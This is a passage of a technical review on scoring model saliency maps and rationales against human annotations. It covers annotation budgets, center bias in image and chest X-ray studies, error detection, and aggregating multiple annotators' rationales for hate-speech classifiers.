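Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, it is better to collect one noisy label for each of many items than to combine several labels for each of fewer items by majority vote. Suppose two classifiers are right 90 and 85 percent of the time, give different answers on 15 percent of items, and are scored against labels from annotators who are right 80 percent of the time. With one label for each of 3,000 items, the apparent difference in accuracy shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, which is 4.2 standard errors. With three labels for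 each of 1,000 items, it shrinks only to 0.04, but that is 3.2 standard errors because there are fewer items.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two each.

More annotators per item can be better when the aim is to match the range of human opinion instead of a single answer. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated people rating how toxic or offensive online comments were, and compared an ideal model with a slightly distorted copy. When they measured the gap between a model's average rating of each comment and people's average rating, they needed at least 25 raters per comment to tell the models apart reliably,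 even with 1,000 comments. When they counted only which model was closer on each comment, adding comments helped more than adding raters.

A total of 25,000 ratings is far beyond most budgets, but later work by the same group, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), reports that about 1,000 can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. It recommends more items for testing agreement with a majority vote, and often more than ten raters per item for capturing the spread of opinion. The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), found that 1,000 annotations were enough on at least one metric in every dataset, but that may not be the metric a researcher wants to use.

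These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same people usually annotate many texts, and their habits affect all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters with 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged for safety. They compared an ideal model with one in which they had randomly changed some of the answers. The table shows the smallest number of ratings they tried that separated the two models by F1:

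| Share of answers changed | Raters sampled separately for each conversation | Same raters for all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 50,000 |

They tried only nine budgets, so the tenfold increase in the second row is approximate. Still, it shows that a calculation that ignores annotators' habits can badly underestimate the budget needed to detect a small difference. In the earlier example with a true difference of 0.03, suppose the measured difference between the models varies from annotator to annotator, because of their habits, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the same five annotators, those habits alone leave a standard error of 0.02/√5, or about 0.009, however many texts they mark. Recruiting more annotators reduces that error, even if each text is still marked by only one of them.

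These studies concern labels and ratings, but the same logic applies to rationales if researchers treat each text, rather than each word, as one observation. Errors on neighboring words tend to occur together, so 100 posts of 23 words each are much closer to 100 observations than to 2,300.

If only one person marks each text, however, researchers cannot measure agreement or estimate a noise ceiling. A sensible compromise is to divide most of the texts among many annotators, one per text, and have several people mark every text in a smaller random sample.

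## Model attention and human regions scored on the same images

Image studies often have several people mark the same pictures, so researchers can score a model and a person with the same metric. The result depends on whose marks serve as the reference and which person is compared with the model. It also depends on center bias, people's tendency to look at and mark the middle of a picture whatever it shows. A map that always highlights the middle can therefore resemble human marks without containing any information about the picture.

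### Questions about photographs

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared people with models that answer questions about photographs, such as which game someone is playing. Each crowd worker saw a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and used the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help answer the question. The sharpened areas became that worker's map. To check the maps, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened photographs to other people, who answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0 percent for people shown the originals. The maps therefore usually contained enough evidence to answer the question, although another part of the photograph might sometimes have been equally useful.

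For the comparison with models, Das and colleagues had three workers make maps for each of 1,374 questions, so the same crowd supplied both the reference and the human comparison. They reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid and calculated rank correlations. They tested two models, one of which produced separate maps for the words, phrases and whole question, and a program that predicts where people look in a photograph when they haven't been asked a question about it.

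| Map compared with workers' maps | All maps | Without center-heavy worker maps |
|---|---|---|
| Another worker | 0.623 | not reported |
| Free-viewing prediction | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Center of the picture | 0.458 | 0 or lower |
| Co-attention model, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Co-attention model, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Stacked attention model | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention model, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |

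By the square-root rule, a perfect model would score at most √0.623, or about 0.79, against one worker, and the best model scored a third of that.

But this rule assumes that workers' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if workers shared a habit of sharpening the middle first. The center map is the same for every photograph, yet it scored far higher than any of the models. Two workers' maps that each have a correlation of 0.458 with the center map would have a correlation of 0.458², or 0.21, with each other even if they shared nothing else. The center could therefore account for about a third of the agreement between workers.

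A partial correlation removes this shared component. If r is the correlation between two maps, and a and b are their correlations with the center map, it is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For two workers, this adjustment lowers the score from 0.623 to about 0.52. The free-viewing prediction's score falls from 0.497 to about 0.22 because its correlation with the center map was 0.877. These figures are rough because they use averages over all the photographs. Das and colleagues did not report how closely the models' maps matched the center, so the models' scores can't be adjusted in the same way.

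Some of the preference for the center is justified. Important objects are often in the middle of a photograph, and Das and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the questions probably asked about those objects. The correlations don't show whether workers sharpened the middle for this reason or out of habit, so we can't tell how far 0.79 is from the true ceiling.

Das and colleagues made their own correction by removing every worker's map that correlated positively with the center map. All the models' scores fell sharply, but the free-viewing prediction fell below zero and the whole-question map scored highest, at 0.114. This is some evidence that the whole-question map depended on the question. However, the correction keeps only cases in which workers avoided the center, so a preference for the center now lowers a score instead of raising it. Without a human score for these cases,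 it is also unclear how good 0.114 is.

Later models do not clearly match the workers' maps any better. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports rank correlations of about −0.20 and an IoU of about 0.01 for two versions of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. That paper used a different method to find the regions that mattered to the model, so the fall from 0.26 to −0.20 does not measure how models have changed.

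The human reference can also differ between studies. *GLIMPSE* (2025) uses the same dataset but averages the maps of at least three workers for each question. Under the square-root rule, averaging three maps raises the ceiling from 0.79 to 0.91. A model that scored 0.264 against single workers would score about 0.31 against the averaged maps without resembling people any more closely.

### Scores as a share of human agreement

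Some researchers divide a model's score by the agreement between people and report the result as a percentage. *Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) did this with maps from ClickMe, an online game in which players painted the parts of a photograph most useful for recognizing the object in it. A neural network was given only those parts, and players earned more points the faster it identified the object. The game produced 472,946 maps from 1,235 players.

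The players' maps served as both the reference and the human comparison. Linsley and colleagues compared two randomly chosen players' maps of the same image and found an average rank correlation of 0.58 over 10,000 images. They defined this value as 100 percent.

| Map | Share of human agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image classifier | 44% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 with added attention modules | 64% | 0.37 |
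| The same, trained to match players' maps | 89% | 0.51 |
| Another player | 100% | 0.58 |
| Perfect model, by the square-root rule | 131% | 0.76 |

On this scale, 100 percent is the score of a second player, and a perfect model could score about 131 percent.

The bottom of the scale is also misleading. Linsley and colleagues paired players' maps of two different images and found an average correlation of 0.18, which must come from shared habits about position. They used 0.18 as the chance level for their significance tests. But each of those maps also contains one player's noise and the details of one image, which lower the correlation. If unrelated maps share only a common pattern of favorite positions, the square-root rule implies that the pattern would have a correlation of √0.18, or 0.42, with a typical player's map, which is 73 percent of human agreement. One map used for every image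 could therefore score higher than all the networks that had not trained on players' maps. Linsley and colleagues did not test such a map, so this is only an estimate.

The network with the highest score had trained on other maps made by the same group of players, so it could have learned the players' habits as well as the visual evidence they marked. It probably did learn some useful evidence, because training on the maps reduced the share of images for which its top five guesses missed the right answer from 31.0 to 27.7 percent. People could also identify animals in briefly shown photographs with no loss of accuracy when they saw only the 6 percent of pixels that players had marked as most important.

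Researchers still report scores this way. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four models to write captions and compared their attention weights with the eye movements of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. Twenty-seven of the students said what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and the other 22 described the whole scene. The students' eye movements served as both the reference and the human comparison.

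The average rank correlation between two students was 0.272 in the first task and 0.248 in the second. Christian and colleagues call these values the "human upperbound" and report that the models reached between 47 and 89 percent of them. If the students' errors were independent, the square-root rule gives higher ceilings of 0.52 and 0.50, and the same models reached between 24 and 47 percent of those.

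Models that generated captions with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored higher than those that used a transformer, but the LSTM models' maps were much more diffuse. Rank correlation cannot measure this difference because it uses only the order of the attention scores.

Christian and colleagues also found that the LSTM models' maps changed less between the two tasks than the students' did, but the difference nearly disappears after correcting for noise in the students' eye movements. The correlation between tasks was 0.745 and 0.767 for the two LSTM models and 0.658 for the students' average maps, a figure that noise lowers. With 27 and 22 students, the reliabilities of the average maps are about 0.91 and 0.88, and dividing 0.658 by √(0.91 × 0.88) gives a corrected correlation of about 0.74.

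### Radiologists' gaze

Center bias is even stronger in chest X-rays, because the lungs and heart are in nearly the same place in every image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who each read the same 91 X-rays while dictating reports. For the human comparison, it scored each radiologist's gaze against a reference, the average gaze map of the other four.

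Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared maps by ordinary correlation. They also built a center map for chest X-rays by lining up the lungs and hearts in all the images and averaging where the radiologists had looked. The corrected score subtracts a map's correlation with this center map from its correlation with the reference:

corrected score = correlation with the reference − correlation with the center map

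| Map compared with four radiologists | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention modules | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The paper's table of uncorrected results has the names of the corrected scores as column headings, but the accompanying text makes clear that the figures are uncorrected.

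Before the correction, an outline of the lung area matched the four radiologists' regions as well as their colleague's regions did, so anyone could have reached the human score by outlining the lungs, without looking for disease.

A radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with that of four colleagues reading the same X-ray, and 0.604 with the average gaze over all X-rays. The corrected score of 0.028 is the difference between the two, so it means that knowing which X-ray the radiologist was reading added very little, not that the radiologists disagreed. One reason may be that the average over all X-rays combines hundreds of readings, while the average of four colleagues is noisier. Another may be that radiologists search the whole chest before they decide that nothing is wrong. The corrected human score was 0.048 on the 74 X-rays that most of them considered abnormal, compared with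 −0.056 on the 17 normal ones.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after the correction, a model's maps can be as similar to radiologists' gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. The scores of 0.029 and 0.028 support this only weakly, because both are barely above the 0 that a random map would score. The model also scores lower than the radiologist on a second measure, which is how often a map gives a higher value to a point where radiologists looked than to a point drawn from the center map. The fifth radiologist scored 0.558 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.529, compared with 0.5 for chance.

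Even a perfect record of a radiologist's gaze would not show which regions served as evidence. A radiologist has to look at healthy lung to rule out disease there, while a faithful attention map should highlight only the regions that influenced the model's answer.

### Outlines of disease on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, avoided this problem by asking radiologists to outline the disease itself. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines for ten findings in a test set of 668 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. For the human comparison, three other radiologists, certified in Vietnam, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point for each finding. Both groups knew which findings were present, so unlike radiologists making a diagnosis, they could disagree only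 about location.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods of producing maps, and Grad-CAM generally did best. Its average IoU with the reference was 26.6 percent below that of the comparison radiologists. This difference is relative, so if the radiologists' IoU were 0.50, Grad-CAM's would be about 0.37. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent. But Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and consolidation (filling of the air spaces with fluid or other material). On consolidation, its IoU was 56.1 percent higher than theirs.

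Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the confidence interval for consolidation runs from 42.7 to 69.4 percent. There are several better ones.

The radiologists may have drawn different boundaries around the same disease. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists use some discretion in deciding where a finding ends, and may learn different conventions in different countries. If the reference covers 100 square centimeters and another radiologist outlines only the densest 40, the two outlines have an IoU of 0.40. A coarse map that covers the whole reference and another 100 square centimeters of healthy lung scores higher, at 0.50. Grad-CAM's regions tended to be much larger than the radiologists' outlines, which would help it in such cases and hurt it on small lesions.

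The radiologists may also have placed the disease in different parts of the lung. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) lists their hit rates for each finding, which help to separate these two explanations. For atelectasis, the comparison radiologists' most representative point fell inside the reference in 87 percent of cases. The radiologists usually agreed on the location, so their outlines probably differed mainly in extent. For consolidation, the hit rate was only 51 percent, so they often disagreed about the location too.

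A third possible reason is that Saporta and colleagues left out X-rays on which the classifier had missed the finding, to avoid penalizing Grad-CAM for the classifier's mistakes. This favors Grad-CAM because its maps overlapped the reference more when the classifier was more confident. When the missed findings and false alarms were included, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists on seven of the ten findings instead of five. But the radiologists were scored on the same selected X-rays, so any that were easy for everyone would have raised their scores too.

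Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any of the ten findings, so its lead on the two findings does not show that it located disease better than they did. The two metrics can also conflict on a single image. In one X-ray, the map for fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit because its highest point was inside the reference.

### Faithful maps with low scores

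A low score could mean that the classifier used the wrong part of the image, that the map misrepresented the classifier, or both. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results. They worry most that someone will reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

Wienholt and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by building MedicalPatchNet, a classifier whose maps come directly from how it computes its answer. It divides an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately for each finding, and averages the scores, so each square's score is its exact contribution to the answer. The classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type.

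On Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, MedicalPatchNet's maps had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 0.814 for the comparison radiologists. So even when maps correctly show which areas produced the model's answer, their highest points can fall outside the radiologists' regions about half the time.

A classifier could, for example, score low on enlarged hearts because it uses the same evidence as radiologists in a different but reasonable way. Radiologists usually outline the whole heart, but a classifier may need only the heart's edge to detect that it is too wide, so the highest point of a faithful map could fall just outside the outline. MedicalPatchNet's hit rate for this finding was 0.269, compared with 0.972 for the radiologists.

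A map can also score poorly because it correctly shows a flaw in the model. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture is marked with the letter R and every other X-ray with an L. A classifier could learn to rely on the letters and ignore the bones. A map that correctly highlighted the letter would never hit a fracture, while one that highlighted random bones sometimes would. In a real example they found, the ordinary network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Its maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. MedicalPatchNet's map traced the tube most clearly.

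The choice of X-rays can even change which method's maps score higher. On X-rays where the classifier had correctly detected the finding, a variant of Grad-CAM had a higher average IoU than MedicalPatchNet's best maps (0.238 compared with 0.168). When Wienholt and colleagues also included false alarms and missed findings, MedicalPatchNet scored higher (0.069 compared with 0.054).

Center bias can also produce high scores for particular diseases. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reference to test three language models that accept images: the general-purpose GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Google's medical model MedGemma. They placed an 8-by-8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. This measures whether a model can locate disease when asked, not what it relied on for a diagnosis.

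| | Average hit rate over nine findings |
|---|---|
| Comparison radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

GPT-4 had a higher hit rate than GPT-5 on enlarged hearts, 89.1 percent compared with 72.0 percent. But GPT-4 chose central cells for nearly every enlarged heart, and a central cell usually contains the heart. It also tended to choose a central cell for edema, or fluid in the lungs, which was often wrong because the cell lay over the heart. GPT-5's choices varied more with the disease. MedGemma favored certain cells even more strongly than GPT-4 did. When Gosai and colleagues turned off the randomness in its answers, it chose one of the same two cells 96.7 percent of the time. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may locate disease better,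 but a high hit rate on a disease with a fixed location would still be weak evidence that a model had examined the image.

### Maps as a warning of wrong predictions

In a hospital, the practical reason to look at a saliency map is to notice when the classifier is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested how well maps located disease and whether they helped to detect errors. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

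The location test used 520 findings from Saporta and colleagues' X-rays. The same two groups of radiologists served as the reference and the human comparison. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 with the convolutional network and 0.381 with the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

The error test did not use any region that an annotator had drawn. Instead, a program located the lungs and heart, and Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated in that part of the image:

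concentration = share of the map inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers 60 percent of the image and contains 90 percent of the map's total score, the concentration is 1.5. An evenly spread map has a concentration of 1. The measure needs no human marks, so a hospital could calculate it for every new patient. It can show that a map falls outside the chest, such as on the patient's shoulder or a letter in the corner of the image, but not whether it falls on a diseased or healthy part of the lung.

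Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the classifiers reported were false alarms, so a warning of likely errors would have been useful. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from two signs of confidence: how far the classifier's output was from its decision threshold, and how much that output changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted the detector on NIH patients, then fitted another that also used the map's concentration. They scored each detector by the probability that it gives a correct report a higher value than a false alarm, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows how much adding concentration changed this score.

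| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Vision transformer | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either classifier at any site. The classifiers' confidence alone was more useful, though far from reliable. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the reports lowered this to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3 percent.

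Chapagai and colleagues explain the result by noting that a false alarm can also come from strong evidence inside the chest. The classifier may mistake a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumor, and the map will then highlight the lung just as it would for a real tumor. The convolutional network's maps had typical concentrations between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct reports and false alarms.

The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between concentration and correctness reversed. Among NIH patients, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such reports were more likely to be right. Much of this change probably came from a different mix of diseases, since for most individual findings concentration separated correct reports from false alarms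 only slightly better than chance.

This result is good evidence against using chest concentration as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence against having a radiologist look at the map, because Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers. It also does not show whether overlap with a radiologist's outline would reveal errors. A hospital could not use this overlap as an automatic check, since new X-rays have no outlines and a false positive has no diseased region to outline.

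Concentration helped detect missed findings in some cases, but only after Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with correct diagnoses from the new hospital. The score then rose by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two classifiers at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. They recommend using such diagnoses to adjust the classifier's decision thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected less than 1 percent of edema cases at Stanford, even though it ranked patients with edema well above most of those without it.

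## Scoring a model against several human rationales instead of one

Suppose a long film review praises the acting in one sentence and the script in another. Ten words about either one are enough to show that the review is positive. Half of the annotators mark the words about the acting, and half mark the words about the script. Both groups are right, so there is no single correct rationale.

A model that relies only on the acting words has an F1 of 1 with half of the annotators and 0 with the others, for an average of 0.50. A model that relies only on the script words gets the same average. A map of all 20 words shares 10 with every annotator, so its F1 with each of them is 2 × 10 / (20 + 10), or 0.67. This is the highest possible average, although no annotator gave that rationale. A map with m words from the two sets averages m / (10 + m), whichever sentence the words come from, so adding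 more of them always raises the average.

Majority voting doesn't solve this, because each of the 20 words has exactly half the votes. Requiring more than half keeps none of them, and requiring at least half keeps them all.

The same problem arises with images. *GLIMPSE* maps the parts of a photograph that influenced a language model's answer, and gives two examples in which the model answered correctly but its map scored negatively against human maps. In the first, the question was what type of court a photograph showed. The human viewers concentrated on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and painted lines, which are better evidence of a clay tennis court. In the second, the question was whether people in a boat were going forward or backward. The human viewers looked at the boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash.

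DFKI, a German AI research center, points out that comparing explanations with human annotations assumes that an accurate model uses the intended rationale. These two examples contradict that assumption, but they don't show how often it fails. A deletion test in the same paper suggests that people usually mark regions that matter to the model. The test removed up to 30 percent of each image, starting with the parts ranked most important, and measured the model's average confidence as parts were removed, scaled so that 1 is its confidence with the full image. The average was 0.617 when the ranking came from the GLIMPSE maps and 0.589 when it came from the human maps, so removing what people had marked lowered the model's confidence slightly more.

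### What each kind of reference rewards

Researchers can use several rationales without forcing them into one. The table scores three maps of the film review in five ways.

| Map | Average F1 | F1 with the union | Soft IoU | Best F1 with any annotator | F1 with each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten acting words | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0 |
| All 20 words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
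| Five words from each set | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The union contains every word that anyone marked. A model can therefore raise its score by highlighting more words, and one annotator who highlights the whole text turns the whole text into the reference. Researchers could instead measure only the share of the model's highlighted words that fall inside the union. All three maps would then get a perfect score, but so would a map that highlights only one word from the union.

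A soft reference records the share of annotators who marked each word, here 0.5 for all 20. Soft IoU adds up the smaller of the map's value and the reference's value for each word, then divides by the sum of the larger values. A map that gives all 20 words a weight of 0.5 therefore scores a perfect 1. But the soft reference doesn't record which words the same annotator marked together. If every annotator had picked ten of the 20 words at random, the expected shares would be the same. A soft reference can therefore be used to test whether a model predicts how often people mark a word, but not whether its map contains a reason that any of them would give.

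Scoring each map against the annotator it matches best rewards a complete reason. The ten acting words get a perfect score, while the mixture of five and five, which may not make sense as a reason, gets 0.50. But a single careless annotator can give a bad map a high score. For example, a map of only the first word would perfectly match the careless crowd workers in Chiang and Lee's experiments. If one annotator in ten marks only the first word, the chance of including at least one such annotator is 27 percent with three annotators and 65 percent with ten. Scores therefore rise with the number of annotators even if the model stays the same. A fair human comparison would score each person against their best match among the others, using the same number of rationales as for the model.

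Researchers can also report a separate score for each annotator or group. The scores of 1.00 and 0 show that the first map contains the reason given by one half of the annotators but not the other. With many annotators, though, researchers will want to summarize the scores, and the summary can be gamed. Rewarding a higher minimum score favors the map of all 20 words. Rewarding a smaller gap between the highest and lowest scores favors that map too, but it also favors a map of unrelated words that scores 0 with everyone.

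### Training on majority, union, random and soft rationales

Muscato and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on several of these references. They used BERT for HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT for HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more. They also compared two training methods. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) penalizes the squared difference between a classifier's attention weights and the human marks. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first trains the model to predict hidden parts of human rationales, then trains it to classify posts.

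The table shows the results for SRA. "IoU" is the thresholded score, which requires a rationale to overlap a human one by more than half. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Trained on | HateXplain: IoU | F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rationales | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
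| Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft rationales | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

In the published version, Muscato and colleagues conclude that union, random and soft references capture human variation better than majority ones. Their results support this for labels. The soft version of SRA was trained on soft rationales and on the share of annotators who chose each label, and it predicted those shares more closely than the majority version did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions) was 0.120 instead of 0.180 on HateXplain and 0.048 instead of 0.061 on HateBRXplain. The soft version's accuracy on majority labels was about one point lower on HateXplain and slightly higher on HateBRXplain.

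For rationales, soft training had the best F1 and AUPRC on HateXplain, but majority training was best on all three scores on HateBRXplain. The results of soft training also depended heavily on the loss function. The version in the table minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A version with a different loss function had an IoU score of only 0.372 on HateXplain and 0.105 on HateBRXplain.

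A "soft" score can still favor a model that ignores disagreement among annotators. The appendix defines soft accuracy as the sum, over the labels, of the share of annotators who chose each label times the model's predicted probability for it. Suppose two of three annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive". A model that predicts exactly those shares scores (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.56, while a model that gives "hateful" a probability of 1 gets the highest possible score, 0.67. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it is lowest when the model's distribution is identical to the annotators'.

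Soft training can also merge several people's reasons into one. On the post about "idiot liberal progressives", the majority-trained model marked exactly the six words that annotator 1 had marked. The soft model marked nine, which is every word that at least one of the three annotators had marked. Muscato and colleagues see this as a sign that soft training captures the diversity of rationales better. But no single annotator marked all nine words, and the soft model's average F1 with the three annotators was 0.82, lower than the majority-trained model's 0.87. The soft model also gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hateful" 0.3, nearly the reverse of the annotators' votes.

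### The score for random words

On HateXplain, the model trained on random words had the highest IoU score, 0.557, compared with 0.539 for the model trained on majority rationales. It had lower F1 and AUPRC scores than the majority-rationale model, and it classified 65.9 percent of posts correctly, compared with 69.6 percent. Even so, there needs to be an explanation for why training on random words gave a higher IoU score than training on human rationales.

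Muscato and colleagues say they sampled the words randomly, but not how many they took or from which part of the post. They almost certainly didn't draw them from the whole text. Five words drawn at random from a typical 23-word HateXplain post would overlap a five-word rationale by more than half only 0.3 percent of the time, and a model trained on such words would learn nothing about what people mark.

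The random words more likely came from those that at least one annotator had marked. In that case, the random reference is the union of the annotators' rationales with some words randomly missing. The missing words differ from post to post, and because SRA minimizes squared differences, these omissions tend to average out over thousands of posts. The model should then learn roughly what it would learn from the union. The F1 scores for random words and the union differ by less than 0.03 on both datasets, which fits this explanation.

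The comparison with majority rationales may also be unfair. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so 0.557 appears to come from a single run. The majority scores in the table are the same as the five-run averages in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, which introduced SRA. Those five runs had a standard deviation of 0.005, so chance variation in the majority runs is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.018. But the random version could vary more, since both its training and its choice of words depend on chance.

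The two models' attention maps may also have been calculated differently. The original SRA used attention from the special token that BERT uses to classify a text, while Muscato and colleagues got better results on HateXplain by averaging the attention from all tokens. The difference of 0.018 is also smaller than the effect of changing another setting. In the original SRA experiments, raising the weight of the attention penalty from 5 to 20 increased the IoU score by 0.021.

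MRP has a similar problem. On HateXplain, its IoU score rose from 0.141 with majority rationales to 0.495 with the union, but the 0.141 matches a figure from earlier research, so the gain may come from a different implementation. On HateBRXplain, the score was lower with the union (0.356) than with majority rationales (0.447).

For SRA on HateBRXplain, random words scored far below majority rationales (0.373 compared with 0.716). Higher agreement between annotators should make the references more similar and bring their scores closer together, so this gap is not good evidence that random words work well when annotators disagree and badly when they agree. With two annotators, the IoU between the words that both marked and the words that either marked equals the IoU between the annotators' own rationales, which averages 0.67 in this dataset. A model that selected exactly the words that either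 marked would therefore still overlap well with the words that both marked.

It is also unclear what "majority" means with only two annotators. The original SRA paper describes a rule that keeps words marked by at least half of the annotators. If Muscato and colleagues applied that rule here, the majority rationale and the union would contain the same words, so the difference between 0.716 and 0.321 could not come from the reference.

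The experiments on the two datasets also differ in language, number of labels, underlying model and training settings. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers could split one dataset's posts by how much the annotators agreed, and train several models on each part with different random seeds.

### Whose rationales models match

If people from different groups mark different words, one reference may represent some of them better than others. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 annotators in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and by whether they identified as Black, Latino or White. Each text had one annotator from each group, who chose their own label and marked the words that supported it.

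Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only for texts on which all six groups had chosen the same label.

| | Texts annotated | Same label from all groups | F1 between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent (customer reviews) | 480 | 209 | 0.60–0.67 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 263 | 152 | 0.52–0.64 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 500 | 161 | 0.41–0.52 |

White annotators of both ages agreed most with the other groups on average, and younger Black annotators agreed least.

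Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 transformer models and mapped the importance of each input word with attention rollout and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back to those words. On the customer reviews, the relevance maps matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group. The film reviews showed the same pattern, except that younger White annotators matched better than older White ones. On the common-sense questions, the match barely differed between groups. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models tend to match older and White annotators best, possibly because the training texts reflect how those people write.

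The differences between groups were small. For the relevance maps, the F1 between a model and a group averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best and worst group averaged 0.054. Part of that gap could come from how many words each group marked, because Jakobsen and colleagues kept as many words from a model's map as the group marked on average. If the model and the group each mark 30 percent of the words at random, their expected F1 is about 0.30, and at 35 percent it is about 0.35. A group that marked five percentage points more words would have an F1 about 0.05 higher by chance, which is about as large as the average gap.

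A more serious problem is that an average F1 of 0.29 is roughly what randomly chosen words would score, since annotators marked between 30 and 33 percent of the words. Some models did better, with DistilRoBERTa reaching 0.36, but the average map barely resembled any group's rationales. A score corrected for chance, such as kappa, would better show whether the models really favored some groups.

The experiment also can't show how much of the disagreement between people came from their age or ethnicity. Each group supplied only one rationale per text, so two people from the same group couldn't be compared. Two young Latino annotators might disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with an older White annotator. Jakobsen and colleagues also excluded people whose answers about their ethnicity didn't match their recruitment profile, many of whom had registered as Latino but described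 themselves as White. This made the groups more distinct than they are in the population.

Larger models usually predicted the labels better but didn't match people's rationales better. With attention rollout, the match became slightly worse as models grew, and the rank correlation between size and match was between −0.3 and −0.4 on the three datasets. With relevance propagation, the correlation ranged from −0.3 on the customer reviews to 0.5 on the common-sense questions. The gap between groups didn't depend on size. All 16 models are small and old by current standards, so these trends may not hold for today's language models.

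### Separating mistakes from variation

A reference that includes every word marked by any annotator also includes the words they marked by mistake. Suppose 18 of a post's 23 words are irrelevant, and each annotator has a 0.05 probability of accidentally marking each irrelevant word.

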